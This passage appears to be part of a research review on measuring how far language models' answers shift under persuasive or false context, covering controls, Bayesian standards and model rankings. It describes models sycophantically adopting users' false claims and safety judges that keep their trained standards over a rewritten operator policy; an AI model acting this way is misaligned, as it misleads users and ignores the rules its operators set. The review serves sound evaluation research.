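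It also counted adopted answers rather than measuring probabilities, so messages with similar effects could fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The spread might be smaller for a probability-based score, but a researcher would have to measure it. Until then, a result from one wording is best treated as applying only to that wording. If messages vary by 10 points, as they did for Qwen, wording alone gives the average of four randomly chosen messages a standard error of 5 points, which falls to about 3 with twelve messages.

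The position of the same material also mattered. In another experiment, Dutta and colleagues either spread four messages pressing the model over four turns of a conversation or put them all in the last turn. Qwen gave the false answer to 51 of 110 questions when the messages were spread out and to 21 when they came together. Llama showed a smaller difference that was not significant after correction, and DeepSeek showed almost none.

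Even a challenge with no content can change a model's answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" flipped 46 per cent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. A study of false corrections therefore needs a bare challenge as a control, to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of being challenged at all. The same paper cites evidence that phrasing a user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy.

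Repeating a run exactly is a much weaker check than changing the wording. Dutta and colleagues sent 276 requests three times each and got identical outputs every time. But when they reran 46 saved conversations under a corrected set-up, Llama's correct answers rose from 7 to 16. They had changed several technical details between the runs and couldn't identify the cause. Identical outputs under one set-up therefore don't guarantee the same result after a change of software or settings.

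### Checks to run before trusting a score

1. Measure the same queries with two separate samples of contexts, and correlate the two sets of scores. Comparing the variances alone can make small, noisy scores look reliable.
2. Write several versions of each query and context that keep the meaning fixed, preferably by more than one person. Report the spread, and check whether the ranking of models survives.
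3. Run a control that should have no effect, such as a neutral text or a bare challenge, and compare its score with that of the context.
4. Compare the score with written answers, separately for open and closed queries, and include closed queries whose correct answer is "No".
5. Tell the model to follow the supplied text, then to ignore it, and confirm that the score falls.
6. Rerun a sample of the prompts after any change to the model version, software or output format.

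## What a high or low score shows about a model

A score that passes these checks measures only how far an answer moved. It doesn't by itself show that the model is gullible, now believes the text, will act on it, or is easier to sway than another model, though people often draw these conclusions.

### Is high susceptibility a fault?

Suppose Austria changed its official language to Tagalog after a model's training ended, and a search assistant puts a news report of the change before the query. A model that follows the report gets a high persuasion score and the right answer, while one that still answers "German" gets a low score and the wrong answer. If the report is a hoax, the scores stay the same, but the first model is wrong and the second is right.

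An average over true and false contexts hides whether a model responds differently to the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true and false contexts both raise the target answer's probability by 0.60 in one model, while in another model true contexts raise it by 0.90 and false ones by 0.30. Both models average 0.60 over an equal mix, but separate averages for true and false contexts would show the difference.

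Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, treat too little change in a model's answers as the problem. They studied *judges*, language models that classify requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. They adapted Du and colleagues' susceptibility score by replacing the mutual information with a flip rate, which compares each judge's verdicts with and without an explanation of the request. The explanations covered slang, local terms and recent events, and never changed which verdict was correct.

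The researchers tested 13 judges. One dataset had 194 English requests about things that appeared after July 2024, close to the end of the judges' training data. On these, the explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10 per cent. (F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right.) On 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the explanations did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew the terms.

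The judges kept the same verdict on over 70 per cent of the multilingual items, which Alloula and colleagues find surprising. But a judge that was right without the explanation should keep its verdict, so a low flip rate doesn't prove that a judge is rigid. Nemotron-safety-guard changed its verdicts most often on both datasets, whether the explanation belonged to the request or came from a different one. Its verdicts may be unstable, so a high flip rate doesn't prove that a judge learns from context.

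A second experiment gives better evidence of rigidity because the researchers knew how many verdicts should change. They rewrote the safety policy in the prompt. One version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and another classed even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On the multilingual items, the judges should have changed over 15 per cent of their verdicts but changed only about 5 per cent. Removing the original policy barely affected their accuracy, which suggests that they had been applying standards from their training.

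The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't compete with those standards. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified every item correctly. The Claude models were among the exceptions, and misclassified 15 to 45 per cent of the harmful requests that this rule allowed. When the researchers kept the rewritten policies but labelled the two categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts.

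A company with its own safety policy would want a judge whose verdicts shift more with the supplied context than these judges' verdicts did. But such a judge might also follow false information more readily. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in chatbots. It treats agreement with a user's false claim as ordinary use of context that gives the claim too much weight, and warns that attempts to reduce such agreement could make models less responsive to context in general.

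### How far should the answer move?

To call a movement too large or too small, a researcher needs a standard for the right amount. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which in odds form is:

odds with the context = odds without it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of encountering this context if the target answer is true, divided by the probability of encountering it if the answer is false. In the invented Austria example, Tagalog starts with a probability of 0.02, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose a web page states that Austria's official language is Tagalog, and that such a page is 10 times more likely to appear if the statement is true. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 10 to 49, a probability of 10/59, or about 0.17.

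A model that moves to 0.32 has therefore moved too far, and one that moves to 0.05 has not moved far enough, though both moved in the right direction. A move to 0.32 would be correct if the likelihood ratio were 23. The standard applies only to contexts that offer evidence, not to instructions such as the one to pretend that Austrians speak Tagalog.

The number 10 is hard to justify. Suppose a source is right 95 per cent of the time, there are 50 possible languages, and the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. It would name Tagalog by mistake about once in 1,000 times, which gives a likelihood ratio of 931 and raises the probability of Tagalog to 0.95. If the source were just as accurate but its errors all came from one popular hoax about Tagalog, the ratio would be 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 and the probability would rise only to 0.28.

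A researcher also has to decide how far to trust each source. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) points out that the source of a mathematical proof doesn't matter, since a reader can check the steps, but that it does matter for testimony, which is most of what AI systems receive. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a Bayesian rule that treated every statement as equally reliable just favoured whatever was repeated or recent. When the reliabilities matched how trustworthy the sources were, the rule scored 100, against 74.3 for always keeping the latest statement. Estimating reliability from wording, such as "I think" or "confirmed", failed when the confident sources were wrong.

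One way around the problem is to use evidence whose likelihood ratio can be calculated. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives models a record of coin tosses and then adds 8, 16 or 32 new ones. For example, a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time is about 8 times more likely than a fair coin to produce 12 heads in 16 tosses. But a model that handles coin tosses well may still misjudge a news article.

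Another approach takes the ratio from the model itself. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares two possible answers, c₁ and c₂, and uses the probability that the model assigns to the evidence text x under each:

expected shift = log [P(x | c₁) ÷ P(x | c₂)]

observed shift = log [P(c₁ | x) ÷ P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)]

The correlation between the two shifts is the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*. A model whose shifts were always half the expected size would still have a perfect correlation, so the slope is needed too. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports this slope for Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games. It was about 1, the correct value, in early rounds and fell below 1 later, so the model increasingly underreacted to new evidence. Both measures test whether a model is consistent with its own assumptions, so a model that wrongly assumed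 hoaxes were rare could score well on both while believing every hoax.

Asking a model to state the probabilities works less well. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports an experiment in which 99.0 per cent of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6 per cent of those from Claude were infinite. A ratio is infinite when the model gives the evidence zero probability of appearing if the answer is false. Such a ratio justifies complete certainty from any starting probability above zero, so no shift towards the answer would count as too large by this standard.

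Some faults in a model's updating can be detected without knowing any likelihood ratios. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent pieces of evidence should not change the final probability, because multiplication doesn't depend on order. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested this with evidence about a defendant's guilt. The models came close to Bayesian updating in other respects, but their conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. A model that passes this test could still update too much or too little on every piece of evidence.

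These standards also matter for judging whether deference to users does harm. *BASIL* (2025) separates changes in a model's answer that come from agreeing with the user from changes that the evidence justifies. It finds that agreeing with the user increased errors mostly in models that already changed their answers too much. In a model that changes its answers too little, some extra deference could bring the answer closer to the correct probability, even though deference is a bad reason to change it.

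*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model that can't perceive the world, and therefore whether rules for revising beliefs apply to it. That is a good reason not to call a model irrational. But a user still wants the answer to reflect the evidence in the prompt, and Bayes' rule can be used to judge whether it does.

Human reactions are another possible standard. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models' judgements about belief change in real discussions agreed only slightly with human labels. This matters to anyone who uses models to simulate people, but it doesn't show that the models were swayed too much or too little, because people also overreact and underreact.

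### Does the model now believe it?

A context can raise the probability of "Tagalog" because the model accepts a claim, copies a word from the prompt, or obeys an instruction, and all three can give the same score.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of instructions. They gave models a false context, such as "The capital of France is London", with the question "What is the capital of France?" They told the models either to ignore the context or to follow only the context. A model passed only if it answered "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to follow it. After training on this task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 passed on 85 to 95 per cent of such pairs of prompts. For these models, the same false sentence could have a very high persuasion score or one close to zero, depending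 on the instruction.

The researchers then searched for the mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B. A model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers, and they found one direction in these numbers after layer 16 that controlled whether the model followed the context. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along this direction by hand. The trained model then got 83 per cent of pairs right, against 95 per cent with written instructions. The same adjustment worked on 73 per cent of pairs in the standard chat version, which had no training on the task and did much worse with written instructions. Whether these models use a context therefore depends partly on something other than its content.

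This shows that a model giving the context's answer is weak evidence that it has accepted the claim. It doesn't prove that the models never accept a claim, because a person who has learned something from a document can also set it aside on request and give their old answer.

Copying is harder to rule out. Minder and colleagues note that their methods worked better when the context contained the answer word for word. If the question is (5 + 1) ÷ 2, a model can copy the answer from "(5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 7", but it has to calculate if the context says only "5 + 1 = 8". In the Austria example, a researcher could ask which country Austria might recruit officials from if it wanted people who already spoke its official language. The context doesn't mention the Philippines, so a model that had only copied "Tagalog" would be unlikely to name it.

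In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) checked models' statements in two ways. One model tried to persuade another, and the listener rated its agreement with the claim from 1 to 5. Human readers of 125 conversations judged whether the listener agreed, disagreed or was neutral, and their judgements matched the listener's own rating 76 per cent of the time. After conversations about false claims, the listener also answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject. In 64 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model, it both supported the claim and chose the false answer. This agreement between the two responses makes it unlikely that the rating was a slip, but the listener could still have been going along with the conversation.

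If a model accepts a claim because of the reasons in a text, removing those reasons should weaken the text's effect. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with long political texts. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position on policy questions in 90.0 per cent of cases. When the researchers blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question, Grok still changed its position in 83.3 to 90.0 per cent of cases. The overall slant of the texts may have mattered more than their arguments on each question. But the test used only ten questions, and the researchers acknowledge that similarity in meaning is a rough guide to relevance.

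Even a model that passes all these tests "believes" the claim only in a limited sense. Reading a context doesn't change the model's parameters, so its answers return to the prior distribution when the context is removed.

### Will the model act on it?

Geng and colleagues also tested whether models' actions changed along with their statements. They gave each model a task in which its choice of tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. In one experiment, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions. The table shows how often each model's stated position and its actions changed.

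| Model | Stated positions changed | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

DeepSeek changed its stated position almost twice as often as Claude, but changed its actions only about 60 per cent as often. Ranking the two models by changes in stated position would therefore give the wrong order for changes in action. When one model spent up to ten rounds persuading another, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated positions early, while changes in their actions kept growing.

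The paper's abstract says that changes in behaviour align with changes in stated beliefs, but its results section calls the two partly misaligned. Overall percentages can't show whether they align, because a model that changes 40 per cent of its positions and 40 per cent of its actions could be changing them on entirely different questions. A researcher would have to compare statements and actions question by question.

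Jeong and colleagues asked whether persuasion on one subject affects an agent's work on another. They argued with agents about controversial topics, then gave them unrelated coding or web research tasks. They defined susceptibility as the share of trials in which the agent changed its position and kept the new one through eight unrelated exchanges. Compared with agents that had a neutral conversation, agents exposed to persuasion spent 56 per cent longer on web research and visited 16.3 per cent more domains.

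Susceptibility did not reliably predict these changes. Across combinations of an agent's assigned personality and the persuasive tactic, the researchers found no significant relation between susceptibility and any measure of behaviour (p-values from 0.083 to 0.854). Web activity also rose by similar amounts whether or not the agent had changed its position.

The study doesn't rule out a relation between susceptibility and behaviour, because behaviour varied so much between runs that a modest relation could have gone unnoticed. There was also little reason to expect one, since a new opinion on online privacy has no obvious bearing on research into quitting smoking. The study counts against using susceptibility as a general warning of side effects, but it doesn't show whether an agent would act on the claim it had come to support.

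The size of the effect also depends on the comparison condition. Web research took an average of 96 seconds after persuasion, 61 seconds after a neutral conversation and 83 seconds with no conversation. Persuasion lengthened the task by about 15 per cent compared with no conversation, so much of the 56 per cent increase over neutral conversations comes from the shorter times after those conversations.

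To predict a model's actions, a researcher needs a task in which the target answer would lead to a different action. For Austria, the researcher could ask an agent to order a translation of a form for an Austrian government office, and record which language it chooses with and without the context.

### Is one model more susceptible than another?

Researchers use "susceptibility" for several quantities, and a ranking of models on one may not hold for another. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) measure a further version. They sent six models up to four persuasive messages in favour of a false answer. After each message, they asked the yes-or-no question separately and read the answer from the first token. Their *robustness* score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model was right at first and wrong by the fourth message.

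| Study | What a high susceptibility means |
|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The answer depends strongly on which context precedes the query |
| Alloula and colleagues | Many verdicts change when an explanation is added |
| *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* | An argument changes the answer distribution a lot, in any direction |
| Jeong and colleagues | Many changes of position survive eight unrelated exchanges |
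| Bozdag and colleagues | The model reports much more agreement with a claim after a conversation |
| Huang and colleagues | Many correct answers become wrong (low robustness) |

These measures can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose several messages all argue for the false answer "no", and a model that first said "yes" answers "no" with certainty after every one. Its robustness is zero, the worst possible score. Its susceptibility, measured as the mutual information between message and answer, is also zero, the lowest possible score, because all the messages have the same effect.

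Rankings also change with the subject, even when the measure stays the same. The table gives robustness to basic persuasive messages for five of the models that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Model | General knowledge | Medical questions | Detecting hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
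| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |

Llama was far more robust than Mistral on general knowledge but far less robust on hate speech. The gap on general knowledge shrank from 36 points to 4 when the messages came with a note that gave the speaker authority, because the note made Llama less robust and Mistral more robust.

The score can favour weak models because it divides by all the questions, including those the model got wrong from the start. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and abandons every correct answer, while another answers 90 correctly and abandons 54. The first has a robustness of 50 and the second 46, although the first kept none of its correct answers and the second kept 40 per cent. Dividing by the number of initially correct answers would fix this. The researchers also kept only questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95 per cent confident, which may have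 helped the closely related GPT-4o-mini.

A single fixed prompt makes models easier to compare because they all receive the same text. In a conversation, the persuader replies to the listener, so two models may face different arguments. But a single prompt can't measure the effect of sustained pressure, which can change the ranking. In the study by Bozdag and colleagues, with one message, Llama 3.3 70B was the easiest model to persuade on matters of opinion, and GPT-4o was comparatively resistant. In longer conversations, Claude 3 Haiku was the easiest to persuade, and GPT-4o moved more than GPT-4o-mini.

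A high score may also reflect answers that change without much persuasion. Jeong and colleagues included a baseline with no persuasive tactic:

| Model | Lasting changes, no tactic | Lasting changes, five tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 65.8–80.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51.5% | 63.3–69.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 32.7% | 41.8–45.9% |

Llama is the only model in which every tactic reduced lasting changes compared with the baseline. The tactics added 12 to 18 points for GPT-4.1 nano and 9 to 13 for Mistral. If a researcher compares only the rates with tactics, Llama looks the most susceptible, or nearly ties with GPT-4.1 nano on one tactic.

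Some differences between models hold across methods. GPT-4o-mini resisted false claims better than Llama 3.3 70B in the open-ended conversations of Bozdag and colleagues. It also resisted them better in all three subjects when tested with the prepared messages of Huang and colleagues. Both results concern false claims, so they don't show which model would respond better to a true correction.
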